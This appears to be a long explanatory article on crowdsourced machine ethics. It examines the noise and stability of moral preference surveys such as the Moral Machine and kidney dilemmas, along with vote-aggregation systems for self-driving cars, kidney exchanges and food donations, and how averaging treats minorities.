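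Participants had up to ten sessions of 60 pairs each over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and features rearranged to make the repeats harder to recognise. The researchers recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another, but analysed only the 19 and 52 who gave at least 300 answers.

On pairs with an obvious answer, people gave their usual answer about 99% of the time. On controversial pairs, they departed from it 10% to 14% of the time according to the paper's tables, or 10% to 18% according to its abstract. Only five of the 52 people in the second study always gave the same answer to each of the six pairs. Two answers to the same question differ more often than a person departs from her usual answer. For example, someone who departs from it 14% of the time will give different answers on two random occasions about 24% of the time (2 × 0.14 × 0.86).

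This is consistent with a random utility model, which assumes that people waver when two alternatives are close. In the logistic model, a 14% chance of choosing the less preferred side corresponds to a utility gap of about 1.8. As the model predicts, participants were less consistent when their fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores. They also took longer over answers that went against their usual choice, so haste is unlikely to explain those answers.

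A change in the weights themselves would be more serious. To test for this, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, two models of the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs on average. Some disagreement was inevitable because 60 answers can't determine a model exactly. The researchers therefore simulated a decision-maker who applied a fixed rule without error, and models of its sessions agreed 88.6% of the time.

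They conclude that real participants changed how they made decisions. That is possible, but the simulated decision-maker made no random errors, and a person with constant weights and some noise would also score below 88.6%. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) raises the same difficulty for preferences about financial risk, explaining that any test of stable preferences depends on assumptions about noise and about differences between people.

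Another of the study's comparisons probably understates how much more participants agreed with themselves than with strangers. Models of two different people agreed on 73.4% of pairs, only about six percentage points less than two models of the same person. But the models of different people used all of each person's sessions, while the models of the same person used one session each. The extra data makes the models of different people more precise, which probably raised their agreement.

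These percentages come from kidney dilemmas and may not apply to the Moral Machine. Choices between people and pets, for example, are probably about as stable as choices in the easy kidney pairs. But the format is very similar. Both projects ask people with no personal stake to choose between two sets of features, and both fit a weighted sum to the answers. The kidney results are therefore a good reason to distrust a single answer when the two sides are close.

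Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, studied dilemmas closer to those about self-driving cars. They asked 288 people to judge six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five, using a seven-point scale, and repeated the dilemmas six to eight days later. On average, 14% of participants moved from one side of the scale to the other, and this figure ranged from 8% to 20% across the dilemmas. Just over half reversed their judgment on at least one dilemma.

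Most of the reversals look more like wavering than reasoned revision. If people had changed their minds after thinking about the dilemmas, their new judgments would probably have lasted. But in a third round, participants who had changed their judgment of a dilemma were more likely to change it again. Those who said they had changed their minds after reflection or discussion accounted for less than a fifth of the changes.

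### Telling noise from real change

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the kidney study with far more people. Of 1,410 participants, they analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. People changed their answers about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Models fitted to different sessions from the same person also agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart (rank correlation of −0.12). Constant weights with random noise wouldn't produce this pattern, because the noise would be just as large after one day as after ten. So some of the changed answers probably reflect real changes in preferences, though the effect is weak.

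The researchers split participants at the median on two measures, the stability of their answers and the stability of their fitted models. The 147 people who were stable on both increasingly relied on the feature that mattered most to them. They may have worked out what they cared about, or they may have become tired and looked for a shortcut. A model should follow the change in the first case and ignore it in the second, but the choices look the same in both. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers also need to ask people for their reasons.

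A neural network fitted to each person's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were unstable on both measures than for the stable group. Part of that gap is unavoidable, because no model can reliably predict answers that change at random. But the errors for the unstable group also tended to grow as people answered more questions after the model was trained, which suggests that the models were going out of date.

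### Errors that a larger sample can't remove

With millions of visitors, one might hope that individual errors cancel out. Suppose that person *i* has a true weight wᵢ, that her estimated weight also contains a random error eᵢ, and that the way of asking shifts everybody's estimate by the same amount b. The average estimate for N people is then

average of wᵢ + average of eᵢ + b.

If the random errors are independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, their average has a standard deviation of 2/√N. That is 0.2 for 100 people and 0.002 for a million. Surveying more people does not reduce the shift b. If everyone's views drift in the same direction after the survey, the average will be out of date by the full amount of the drift.

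Even random errors don't cancel completely. If a visitor would save the larger group 90% of the time but clicks at random on a fifth of the dilemmas, she will save it 82% of the time. The logistic model then estimates a utility gap of 1.5 instead of 2.2. Careless visitors therefore have smaller estimated weights and less influence on an average of weight vectors. Errors are also not always independent, as the suspicious dilemma with 649 nearly identical answers shows.

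Two sets of experiments suggest that the way a question is asked can greatly affect moral judgments. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues report six studies, with 719 people in total, in which the action people judged more moral of two could depend on how the researchers asked. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) found that framing affected the judgments of the same people, so differences between groups could not be the cause.

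Awad and colleagues checked the Moral Machine data for some such effects by calculating the AMCEs separately for each of the 13 positions in a session, for the left and right pictures, and for computers and phones. The differences were small and never changed the direction of an effect. The effects were stronger when visitors had opened the written description, so some people may have misread the icons. Visitors had to choose between two deaths in every comparison, so these checks can't show how being forced to choose affected their answers.

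### When clever questions stop helping

Since each visitor answers so few questions, researchers can use *active learning* to choose them more carefully. This method uses a person's earlier answers to select the next question that is expected to reveal the most about her weights. In the logistic model, the information in an answer is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing one side. For the same difference in features, a question with p = 0.5 is about five times as informative as one with p = 0.95. However, people also answer these close questions least consistently.

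Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, simulated people with known weights to see when this becomes a problem. They compared random questions with two adaptive methods. One picked questions near the current boundary between the two answers, and the other, a Bayesian method, estimated how much each possible answer would reduce uncertainty. Both methods beat random questions as long as the weights stayed constant.

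The researchers then changed the simulated people's weights partway through the survey. With five features, the Bayesian method usually recovered and did better than random questions again. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, adaptive questions were often no better than random ones for the rest of the 50-question survey, and sometimes worse. The adaptive methods had chosen their early questions to learn the weights from before the change.

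The Bayesian method kept its advantage when noise affected only the final comparison of utilities, as in the Thurstone-Mosteller model, but mostly lost it when people drew slightly different weights for every question. The advantage also shrank when people decided in ways that a weighted sum represents badly, such as by following a series of if-then rules.

The Moral Machine's data don't have this problem, because it generates dilemmas without regard to a visitor's earlier answers. But a new survey that used adaptive questions to estimate 20 or more weights per person could. Letting people say they are undecided may be a safer way to ask fewer questions. In simulations by Flanigan and Si, this option considerably reduced the number of questions needed, because an undecided answer shows that two alternatives are close or in conflict, which a forced choice would hide.

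### Who played, and what reweighting changed

The Moral Machine website spread by sharing, so it did not reach a random sample of the public. About 70% of its survey respondents were men, and most were college-educated people in their twenties and thirties.

Researchers can partly correct for this by giving more weight to underrepresented groups. If the preference for saving women had an AMCE of 0.08 among men and 0.20 among women, a sample that is 70% male would give an average of 0.116, while equal shares would give 0.14. Awad and colleagues did this for American respondents, using combinations of age, gender, income and education. They multiplied each group's influence by its share of the US population divided by its share of the sample. Only the preference for pedestrians over passengers changed much. The five strongest effects kept their order and nearly the same size.

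This correction assumes that, say, a 60-year-old woman who plays the Moral Machine resembles other women of her age, income and education. She may not, because she chose to visit a website about self-driving cars. The researchers also didn't repeat the exercise for the other 129 countries in their comparison.

Bigman and Gray's experiment is in some ways a better check. Their samples were roughly representative in age, gender and ethnicity, and when participants had to choose between two groups, their answers still followed the Moral Machine's pattern. Adding a third option changed the results dramatically. In the United States and Britain, at least, the answer format seems to affect the results more than who visited the site.

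### Real consequences and uncertain outcomes

Participants' choices in these cartoon dilemmas have no real consequences. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong discuss the objection, made by Bauman and colleagues in 2014, that participants often don't take such dilemmas seriously enough to respond as they would in real life. According to Paulo and colleagues, Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz raised the stakes in a 2021 study by adding real incentives, and found that people preferred random outcomes both in hypothetical decisions and in decisions with incentives. This result supports the criticism of forced choice, although an experiment can't make the stakes life and death.

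The site also tells visitors exactly who will die. An article in The Conversation, published the same day as the 2018 study, objects that a real car may be unable to distinguish a child from a small adult or predict whether a swerve will work. It gives the example of a choice between a 10% chance of killing a child and a 50% chance of killing a pensioner. Making that choice requires knowing how much more important it is to save the child, which a preference between two certain deaths doesn't show.

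The fitted weights seem to provide the missing number. In the illustrative model from *Scaling up*, a girl has a weight of 1.291 and an elderly man 0.263. Multiplying these by the risks gives an expected loss of 0.10 × 1.291 = 0.129 for the girl and 0.50 × 0.263 = 0.132 for the man. By this calculation, the car should risk the girl's life. But the margin is only 0.003, and a slightly different encoding could easily reverse the result.

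The calculation also treats the weights as measures of how strongly people prefer an outcome, but the estimated utility gap is large whenever people choose one side very consistently. If everybody thought it was only slightly better to save the child, nearly all of them would still save her, and the estimated gap would be huge. A survey would have to vary the probabilities of the outcomes to find out what risks people would accept.

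### Practical checks

Future surveys could test for several of these problems with little extra work. The simplest test is to repeat some dilemmas, both within a session and a week or two later. If someone's weights and noise stay the same and she chooses one side of a dilemma with probability p, two of her answers to it agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². For p = 0.9 that is 82%, however long the gap. If agreement fell from 82% within a session to 70% two weeks later, random noise couldn't explain the drop, though people remembering their first answers within the session could make it look larger.

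A survey could also offer an "equal" option that states what the car would then do, such as staying on course. Rao and Kupper proposed a model for choices with ties in 1967. In its logistic form, with a utility difference U between *a* and *b* and a threshold δ,

P(a) = F(U − δ), P(b) = F(−U − δ), P(equal) = 1 − P(a) − P(b).

With δ = 1, a person answers "equal" 46% of the time when U = 0 and 22% of the time when U = 2. The threshold δ may have to differ between features. Someone who refuses on principle to choose between men and women would always answer "equal" to that choice, but could still have a firm view about saving more lives.

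Finally, researchers can report how uncertain each person's weights are. In the earlier pooling example, a visitor's estimated weight was 1.4 with a variance of 0.2, so a 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 2.3. If her preferred side in a new dilemma changes within that range, recording her as undecided would be more accurate than counting a firm vote. The interval covers only uncertainty within the model, so it would not widen if the wording of the question had biased her answers.

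## Combining millions of voter models into one decision

Even if every visitor's weights were accurate and stable, somebody would still have to combine millions of different opinions into one decision. Noothigattu and colleagues, whose paper was the first publication to use the Moral Machine data, built a system that does this. They note that philosophers have not agreed on ethical principles precise enough to program into a machine, and propose using society's combined opinion as an approximation. Part of the idea came from a 2017 position paper by Vincent Conitzer and colleagues, who suggested using models of many people's moral values to cast votes on what a machine should do. Individual mistakes might then cancel out, making the group's verdict better than any one person's.

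### From comparisons to a verdict

The system has four steps:

1. Voters compare pairs of alternatives. The Moral Machine supplied about 18 million comparisons by 1.3 million visitors.
2. A program fits a Thurstone-Mosteller model to each voter's comparisons, which gives voter *i* a weight vector βᵢ.
3. The program averages the N weight vectors into a single vector, β̄ = (β₁ + β₂ + … + β_N)/N. The model with these weights is the *summary model*.
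4. When a dilemma arises, the car uses the summary model to predict how the voters would rank the available alternatives, and applies a *voting rule*, a procedure that turns many rankings into one choice.

The averaging step makes decisions faster. A car in an emergency has a fraction of a second to decide, which is too little time to evaluate 1.3 million models with 23 weights each, or about 30 million numbers, so it uses a summary model with only 23 weights.

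Noothigattu and colleagues intend the vote as a last resort, after the car has tried every technical way of avoiding the dilemma and found no law that dictates an answer. They also hope to add ethical and legal principles over time, so that the vote decides only what those principles leave open.

The website always shows two alternatives, but a real car might have more, such as braking into a wall or swerving to either side. The usual voting rules all follow the majority when there are two alternatives, but they can disagree when there are three or more. *Plurality* picks the alternative that the most voters rank first. The *Borda count* gives each alternative points for its position in every voter's ranking and picks the one with the highest total. *Copeland's rule* picks the alternative that beats the most others in head-to-head majority votes. Choosing between such rules is an old and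 difficult problem, but Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the summary model makes the choice unnecessary.

### Why the voting rule makes no difference

The summary model gives a probability to every possible ranking of the alternatives, and the system treats that probability as the share of voters who hold the ranking. Suppose that there are three alternatives, *a*, *b* and *c*, with the following shares, which come from an example in the paper:

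| Ranking with *a* above *b* | Share | Same ranking with *a* and *b* exchanged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b*, *c* | 35% | *b*, *a*, *c* | 35% |
| *a*, *c*, *b* | 10% | *b*, *c*, *a* | 10% |
| *c*, *a*, *b* | 10% | *c*, *b*, *a* | 0% |

Alternative *a* *swap-dominates* alternative *b* if every ranking that puts *a* above *b* has at least as large a share as the same ranking with *a* and *b* swapped. This holds here because the left-hand share is at least as large as the right-hand share in every row. Similar comparisons show that *a* and *b* both swap-dominate *c*.

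Swap-dominance is a very strong kind of superiority, so a voting rule needs only three modest properties to respect it. The rule must be *anonymous*, meaning that it doesn't matter who holds which ranking, and *neutral*, meaning that it treats all alternatives alike. It must also be *monotonic*, meaning that moving a winner up in some rankings can't make it lose or turn another alternative from a loser into a winner. Plurality, Borda, Copeland and many other common rules have all three properties.

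Suppose such a rule accepted *b* and rejected *a* in the example. Let the 10% of voters who rank *c*, *a*, *b* swap *a* and *b*. This moves *b* up and *a* down, so a monotonic rule must still reject *a*. But the swap also exchanges the two shares in every row, just as if *a* and *b* had exchanged names. Since the rule accepted *b* before, neutrality requires it to accept *a* now, which is a contradiction. A rule with these properties therefore can't accept *b* without also accepting *a*. The general proof makes the same swap in every row where the left-hand share is larger.

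It remains to show that the summary model produces swap-dominance. Write μₐ = β̄·a for the utility of *a* in the summary model, which equals the average of all the voters' utilities for *a*, and suppose that μₐ is at least as large as μ_b. The Thurstone-Mosteller model adds normal noise with variance ½ to each utility and ranks the alternatives by the results. Consider a case in which *a* ends up with a noisy utility of s and *b* with a lower one, t. If *a* had received t and *b* had received s, the ranking would be the same except that *a* and *b* would change places. The first case is more likely than the second by a factor of

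e^(−(s − μₐ)² − (t − μ_b)²) / e^(−(t − μₐ)² − (s − μ_b)²) = e^(2(s − t)(μₐ − μ_b)).

This factor is at least 1, because neither s − t nor μₐ − μ_b is negative. The same is true of every such pair of cases, so *a* swap-dominates *b*.

The alternative with the highest average utility therefore swap-dominates all the others, and every anonymous, neutral and monotonic rule selects it, possibly tied with others. The car only has to calculate β̄·x for each alternative *x* and choose the one with the highest value, without constructing rankings or counting votes.

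The voting rules agree because the summary model describes the public as one average person whose answers vary only through random noise, which removes the disagreements that make voting difficult. Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019), a team that includes Noothigattu, observe in the follow-up paper *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* that the voting rule is a "nonissue" in this system, but that the summary step may significantly reduce accuracy.

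### Removing an alternative

One of a car's options might turn out to be impossible at the last moment. If the car wasn't going to choose that option anyway, its decision shouldn't change. Noothigattu and colleagues call a system *stable* if, whenever removing alternatives leaves at least one of the original winners, the winners from the smaller set are exactly the original winners still in it.

Ordinary elections often lack this property. In one of the paper's examples, half of the voters rank five alternatives in the order *x*, *u*, *v*, *y*, *w*, and the other half in the order *y*, *w*, *x*, *u*, *v*. With 4 points for first place and 0 for last, the Borda count gives *x* an average of 3 points and *y* 2.5, so *x* wins. If *u* and *v* become unavailable, the orders are *x*, *y*, *w* and *y*, *w*, *x*. Then *y* averages 1.5 points and *x* averages 1, so *y* wins, although every voter still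 ranks *x* and *y* in the same order as before. The winner also changes from *x* to *y* under Copeland's rule.

With the summary model, Borda and Copeland are both stable. If *a* swap-dominates *b* but *b* doesn't swap-dominate *a*, then *a* gets a strictly higher score than *b* under either rule. So only the alternatives with the highest average utility can win, and an alternative's average utility doesn't depend on which others are available.

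Swap-dominance alone doesn't guarantee stability under plurality. In the table above, *a* and *b* tie because each is the first choice of 45% of voters, even though *a* swap-dominates *b* and not the other way round. If *c* becomes impossible, the voters who ranked it first all switch to *a*, which then wins alone with 55%. The Borda count picks *a* alone both before and after.

However, this example can't arise from a Thurstone-Mosteller model, because normal noise gives every ranking a positive share. When μₐ is strictly larger than μ_b, every ranking with *a* above *b* is strictly more common than its counterpart, so *a* also gets more first places. Plurality would therefore be stable with the actual summary model too. The counterexample matters for designers who want to use a different voter model.

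### Three voters and their average

These theorems describe the electorate in the summary model, which may differ from the actual collection of voter models. Suppose that there are three voters and two alternatives, *x* and *z*. For the first two voters, the utility of *x* minus the utility of *z* is −1, and for the third it is +3:

| Model | Utility of *x* minus utility of *z* | Probability of preferring *x* |
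|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | −1 | 16% |
| Voter 2 | −1 | 16% |
| Voter 3 | +3 | 99.9% |
| The three voter models mixed equally | | 44% |
| Summary model | +0.33 | 63% |

Two of the three voters prefer *z*, and a voter chosen at random would pick *x* only 44% of the time. Any sensible voting rule applied to the voter models would therefore choose *z*. But the average difference is (−1 − 1 + 3)/3 = 0.33, so the summary model chooses *x* and predicts that 63% of the electorate would pick *x*. The theorem still holds, because every such rule would choose *x* if the electorate matched the summary model.

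Noothigattu and colleagues would have preferred a summary model whose rankings match the average of the voters' rankings as closely as possible, but they found no straightforward way to calculate one, so they match utilities instead. They prove that, for the utility of each alternative, the average weight vector minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. But the proof treats each alternative separately, whereas a vote depends on which of two alternatives the same person prefers. In the example, the summary model picks the wrong winner even though its average utilities for *x* and *z* are exactly right.

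The third voter outweighs the other two because her fitted weights imply a larger utility difference. She doesn't necessarily care more, since very consistent answers or too few answers can also produce large weights. If *x* and *z* differed by one unit of a single feature, the voters' weights for that feature would be −1, −1 and +3. Scaling every voter's weights to the same size would change these to −1, −1 and +1, and the average would favour *z*. Noothigattu and colleagues don't report any such scaling, so people with larger fitted weights count for more in their system.

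Averaging doesn't go wrong like this when the voters' utility differences are spread symmetrically around their average. Adding the noise leaves them symmetric, so a randomly chosen voter prefers *x* more than half of the time exactly when the average difference is positive. The summary model and the voter models then agree about any two alternatives. They can disagree only when the differences are lopsided, as they are when a small group has much larger weights than everyone else. Finding out how often that happens among real visitors would require data.

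### How closely the summary follows the voter models

Noothigattu and colleagues first tested the summary step on simulated voters whose true weights they knew. They compared the summary model's choice with the winner of a Borda count over the individual models. With five alternatives and 10 features, the two matched in up to 93.9% of cases, and agreement rose with the number of voters. Agreement reached 96.2% with three alternatives and still with 10 features, and 94.7% with 20 features and still with five alternatives. The simulated voters' weights came from a bell curve, whose symmetry made the test fairly easy.

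A more demanding test compares the summary model with the 1.3 million models of real visitors. Running a Borda count over all of them would have taken too long, so the researchers estimated its result. They repeatedly picked a voter at random and drew a ranking from that voter's model, then applied the Borda count to the sampled rankings. Across 3,000 test cases, the summary model chose the same winner as this estimate 98.2% of the time with two alternatives and 95.1% of the time with ten. Picking at random would match 50% and 10% of the time.

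The summary step therefore loses little on average, and cases like the three-voter example must be uncommon in the test. But the average depends on which dilemmas are in the test, and the paper doesn't describe how the researchers chose them. If many were lopsided, such as five people against one cat, even a crude summary would have given the same answer as the voter models. The two are more likely to differ when the public is closely divided.

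The 98.2% also measures only how well the summary model reproduces the fitted voter models. If a voter model misrepresents a visitor because it is based on 14 answers or has no feature for something she cares about, the summary model can reproduce the mistake and still score well. Nobody knows what the 1.3 million visitors would choose together, but the researchers could have partly checked the summary model's choices by leaving the most frequently answered dilemmas out of the fitting and comparing its choices on them with the majority's. The paper reports no such comparison.

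A verdict could match the visitors' choices perfectly and still be wrong. In The Outline's *What would the average human do?*, Ariel Procaccia, one of the system's designers, said the system would kill one person to avoid killing two, a criminal rather than someone who isn't a criminal, and a homeless person rather than someone who isn't homeless. The last verdict is particularly doubtful as an expression of the public's will, because many people reject the use of social status when a survey gives them that option.

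The law professor James Grimmelmann told The Outline that crowdsourcing makes an AI ethical or unethical "in the same way that large numbers of people are". Procaccia accepted that democracy has flaws but said it works overall. He called the system a proof of concept and said it was not ready for deployment.

### Breaking ties in a kidney exchange

Two other projects applied similar ideas to decisions that organisations make every day. One concerns kidney exchanges, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. An algorithm selects the set of swaps that produces the most transplants, but several sets often tie. Suppose one patient has blood type A and a donor of type B, while two others have type B and donors of type A. The first patient can swap with either of the others but not both, and an ordinary algorithm picks one for arbitrary technical reasons.

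Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used people's moral judgments to break such ties. Unlike the Moral Machine's designers, they first asked people which features should matter. Each of 100 people recruited online named four attributes that a kidney policy "morally ought to take into account" and four that it ought not to. Age was named 80 times as an attribute to consider and 10 times as one to ignore. Health-related behaviour, such as drinking, was named 53 and 5 times, and general health 44 and 9 times. The researchers kept these three attributes. The instructions had mentioned age as an example, which probably raised its count.

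Another 289 people then compared fictional patients who were 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before their diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. These attributes make eight types of patient, and every participant judged all 28 possible pairs. They chose the young, healthy, light drinker 94.0% of the time and the old, heavy drinker with skin cancer in remission 6.4% of the time.

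Freedman and colleagues fitted a single logistic choice model to all 8,092 answers, so there were no individual voter models and no vote. They express it with a positive score pᵢ for each type of patient:

P(i over j) = pᵢ/(pᵢ + pⱼ).

Each patient type's score is e raised to the power of its utility, with the most popular type's score set to 1. Skin cancer alone lowers the score to 0.236, heavy drinking alone to 0.103, and old age alone to 0.070. A patient with all three has a score of 0.003.

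Another version of the model has a weight for each attribute instead of a separate score for each type. Utilities add up in this version, so scores should multiply, but they don't in the published table. It gives 0.132 for cancer, 0.291 for heavy drinking and 0.089 for both, although the product of the first two is 0.038. The rows are probably in the wrong order. Rearranging them so that the scores multiply correctly gives 0.291 for cancer, 0.132 for drinking and 0.089 for age. These are fairly close to the separate scores, so a weighted sum seems to describe the average answers well when there are only three attributes.

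The algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants, Q. Among the sets of swaps that achieve at least Q transplants, it then chooses the one with the highest total score. A high-scoring patient can therefore never displace two others. Freedman and colleagues imposed this limit because their survey had not asked anyone to choose between different numbers of patients. The Moral Machine's summary model has no such limit, so it can trade the number of people against their age or status.

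The researchers ran 20 simulations, each covering five years of daily matching. About 62% of patients found a match with or without the scores. Without the scores, the rate was about the same for all eight types of patient, but with them it was nearly twice as high for the most popular type as for the least popular. Nearly all of the difference came from pairs that are hard to match, where the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. Other pairs usually found a match either way.

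Noothigattu and colleagues object that these scores measure how often people prefer one patient to another, not how much society benefits from treating each. Freedman and colleagues had the same concern, so they reran the simulation with scores that kept the order but were almost equal, from 1 for the most popular patient type to 0.993 for the least.

In the simulations, the original scores and the nearly equal scores led to almost the same matches, although the change could matter in principle. Suppose two sets of swaps are identical except for two patients. One set includes the most and least popular types, and the other includes two young light drinkers with cancer. The first set has the higher total under the original scores (1.003 against 0.472), but the second has the higher total under the nearly equal scores (1.998 against 1.993). Such cases must have had little effect in the simulations.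 The objection is correct about what the scores mean, but it makes little practical difference when they only break ties. It would be more serious for a system that used the scores to weigh one patient against two.

Freedman and colleagues advise against using their weights in a real exchange. They would first want finer categories than "30" and "70", medical advice for the people making the judgments, and the involvement of patients, donors and hospital staff. The later work has stayed in research. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) reused survey data from the group at Duke University to study how preferences differ between people. Some of the original researchers later ran the repeated kidney surveys that tested whether such preferences are stable.

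### Letting individual models vote on food donations

The food donation project, *WeBuildAI*, keeps the individual models and combines their votes. When a shop or caterer offers surplus food, a dispatcher at 412 Food Rescue chooses which of several hundred organisations receives it, and on a busy day each dispatcher handles more than 100 donations. Before the project, 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations, partly because dispatchers tended to remember the places they had chosen recently.

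The voters were far better informed than typical visitors to the Moral Machine. They were three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors, and many answered around 100 questions. Kahng and colleagues reported that their models were about 90% accurate, which is somewhat higher than the average in the final test.

When a donation arrives, each person's model ranks all the eligible organisations, and the Borda count combines the rankings. This takes about five seconds, which is fast enough for a dispatcher but far too slow for a car. Because the Borda count uses only rankings, someone with large fitted weights has no extra influence. In the three-voter example, it would choose *z* by two votes to one. The researchers did average weight vectors to show participants what each group thought, but they scaled everyone's weights first.

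Votes were weighted by role, as nearly all participants thought they should be. On average, participants gave 46% of the voting power to the staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Because there were so few staff, each staff member's model had about eight times the influence of a donor's. The clients who eat the food had no vote. The researchers relied on the recipient organisations to represent them, partly because the charity had no contact details for clients.

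Once individual models vote, the choice of voting rule matters again. Kahng and colleagues looked for rules that give the same result with predicted rankings as with people's true ones. They assume that each voter has a true ranking σ* and that the model predicts a ranking σ with probability

P(σ) = φ^d(σ, σ*)/Z,

where d is the number of pairs of alternatives that the two rankings put in a different order, φ is between 0 and 1, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A smaller φ means better predictions. The model is most likely to confuse alternatives that the voter ranks close together: it puts two neighbours in the right order with probability 1/(1 + φ), and almost never reverses two that are far apart.

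The Borda count is provably robust to errors in the voter models' predictions. If two alternatives have clearly different average Borda scores, the chance that these errors reverse their order shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. A large family of rules based on head-to-head majorities, including Copeland's, is provably not robust.

Suppose, for example, that 60 voters rank *a* just above *b*, while 40 rank *b* thirty places above *a*. With φ = 2/3, the models predict the order of neighbours correctly 60% of the time and the order of distant alternatives correctly almost always. Only about 36 of the 100 predicted rankings therefore have *a* above *b*, which reverses the majority. The Borda count favours *b* with both the true and the predicted rankings, because 40 leads of thirty places outweigh 60 leads of one. Prediction errors therefore don't change the Borda winner, though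 this doesn't settle whether *b* deserves to win.

The proof assumes that errors are equally common for everyone, which was not the case in the food project. It also assumes that errors are independent from one voter to the next, so it doesn't cover a fault that affects all the models in the same way, such as a badly worded question.

The researchers tested the full system on 1,760 past donations from March to August 2018. They measured inequality between organisations with the Gini index, which runs from 0 if all receive the same number of donations to 100 if one receives everything. The index was 68 for the dispatchers' actual decisions, 42 for the algorithm's and 32 for random choice. Because random choice also reduced inequality, the algorithm's lower index alone isn't evidence that the voting worked. The algorithm also sent more food to poor areas, which is better evidence because random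 choice did not. The median poverty rate in recipients' areas rose from 18.3% to 21.6%, while the median delivery distance fell from 6.15 to 5.5 miles.

The algorithm shows the dispatcher its top twelve organisations, with their Borda scores and how each group ranked them, and the dispatcher makes the final decision. Almost all participants wanted a person to stay in charge, because a dispatcher may know things that aren't in the data. One staff member gave the example of an organisation that loves peaches and bakes peach pies.

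A test on past records can't show whether organisations would have accepted the food or whether volunteers would have agreed to deliver it. *WeBuildAI* announced a trial in daily operations as the next step, but no results seem to have been published. *The Right to AI* (2025) still cites the 2019 study as evidence that community participation can bring an algorithm's decisions closer to local values.

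## What averaging does to minorities, and which rules could replace it

Averaging gives every voter's weight vector the same share in the summary model, but a group with 30% of the voters won't necessarily get its way in 30% of disagreements. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) analyses how often it would in an electorate with only two groups.

### Two groups and one average

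Feffer and colleagues consider two groups of voters. Everyone in a group has the same weight vector, and both groups' vectors have length 1. The minority makes up a share α of the voters, where α < 1/2. Feffer and colleagues ask how often the minority wins when the two groups disagree about a dilemma.

A voter with weights β prefers *x* to *z* when β·(x − z) is positive, so her choice depends only on the direction of the difference vector x − z. The model assumes that difference vectors point in every direction equally often. Two voters whose weight vectors are φ degrees apart then disagree on a fraction φ/180 of dilemmas. They agree on every dilemma at 0°, on half at 90° and on none at 180°.

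The average lies somewhere between the two groups' vectors, at an angle ψ from the majority's. It therefore goes against the majority in a share ψ/180 of all dilemmas. The minority wins every one of these, because a weighted sum of the two groups' utilities can only go against the majority if the minority pulls it that way. Dividing by the share of dilemmas in dispute gives

share of disputes the minority wins = (ψ/180)/(φ/180) = ψ/φ.

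To find ψ, draw the majority's vector along the horizontal axis. The average then has a horizontal part of (1 − α) + α cos φ and a vertical part of α sin φ, so

tan ψ = α sin φ / (1 − α + α cos φ).

For a minority of 30%, the formula gives:

| Angle between the groups | Dilemmas in dispute | Angle between majority and average | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 8.9° | 30% |
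| 90° | 50% | 23.2° | 26% |
| 120° | 67% | 25.3° | 21% |
| 150° | 83% | 18.8° | 13% |
| 170° | 94% | 7.3° | 4% |

The minority gets nearly its proportional share when the groups almost agree, and very little when they are almost opposed. Only the part of its vector at right angles to the majority's can change the direction of the average. When the two vectors are 150° apart, most of the minority's vector points directly against the majority's, and that part only shortens the average. The car's decisions depend only on which alternative scores higher, so the length of the average doesn't affect them.

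### When voters misreport their weights

These figures assume everyone answers honestly. Suppose instead that each group can report any weight vector of length 1 and wants the average to point as close as possible to its own true direction.

A minority that makes up a fraction α of the respondents can turn the average away from the majority's reported vector by at most arcsin(α/(1 − α)), which is about 25° for a minority of 30%. To turn it that far, the minority must report a vector at right angles to the resulting average, about 115° from the majority's. If its true vector is 90° from an honest majority's, it does best by exaggerating the disagreement, which raises the share of disputes it wins from 26% to 28%. If the true angle is 150°, it does best by understating the disagreement, which raises its share from 13% to 17%.

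The majority can do much more, because it has enough votes to cancel the minority's sideways pull and make the average point in any direction it likes, whatever the minority reports. If the groups are 90° apart and the minority reports honestly, the majority only has to tilt its report 25° away from the minority to make the average match its own true vector exactly. The minority's share of disputes then falls from 26% to zero.

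This outcome is also a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither group can do better by changing only its own report. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute in any such equilibrium. If the average differed from the majority's true vector, the majority could still improve its position, so the outcome would not be an equilibrium.

A stable outcome exists only if the angle between the groups is less than 180° − arcsin(α/(1 − α)). The limit is about 155° for a minority of 30% and 125° for one of 45%. Suppose the 30% minority is 170° from the majority. If the majority tilts its report by 25° to one side, the minority does best by pulling the average further in that direction, which leaves it 51° from what the majority wants. The majority would then tilt the other way, the minority would reverse its pull, and so on.

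Feffer and colleagues argue informally that group members can answer strategically without coordinating, as long as each knows the direction of the average and the sizes of the groups. But one visitor among 1.3 million hardly moves the average, and visitors to the Moral Machine had little reason to lie, since their answers would not control any car. Strategic answers are a more serious concern for a system that people know will control real decisions, especially if someone organises a campaign.

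### How far the result reaches

The most important assumption is that all weight vectors have the same length. But in Noothigattu and colleagues' voting system, people with larger fitted weights count for more. If the minority's vectors were three times as long as the majority's, a 30% minority at 90° to the majority would win 58% of disputes. The real system could give a minority too much influence as easily as too little, depending on whose fitted weights are larger.

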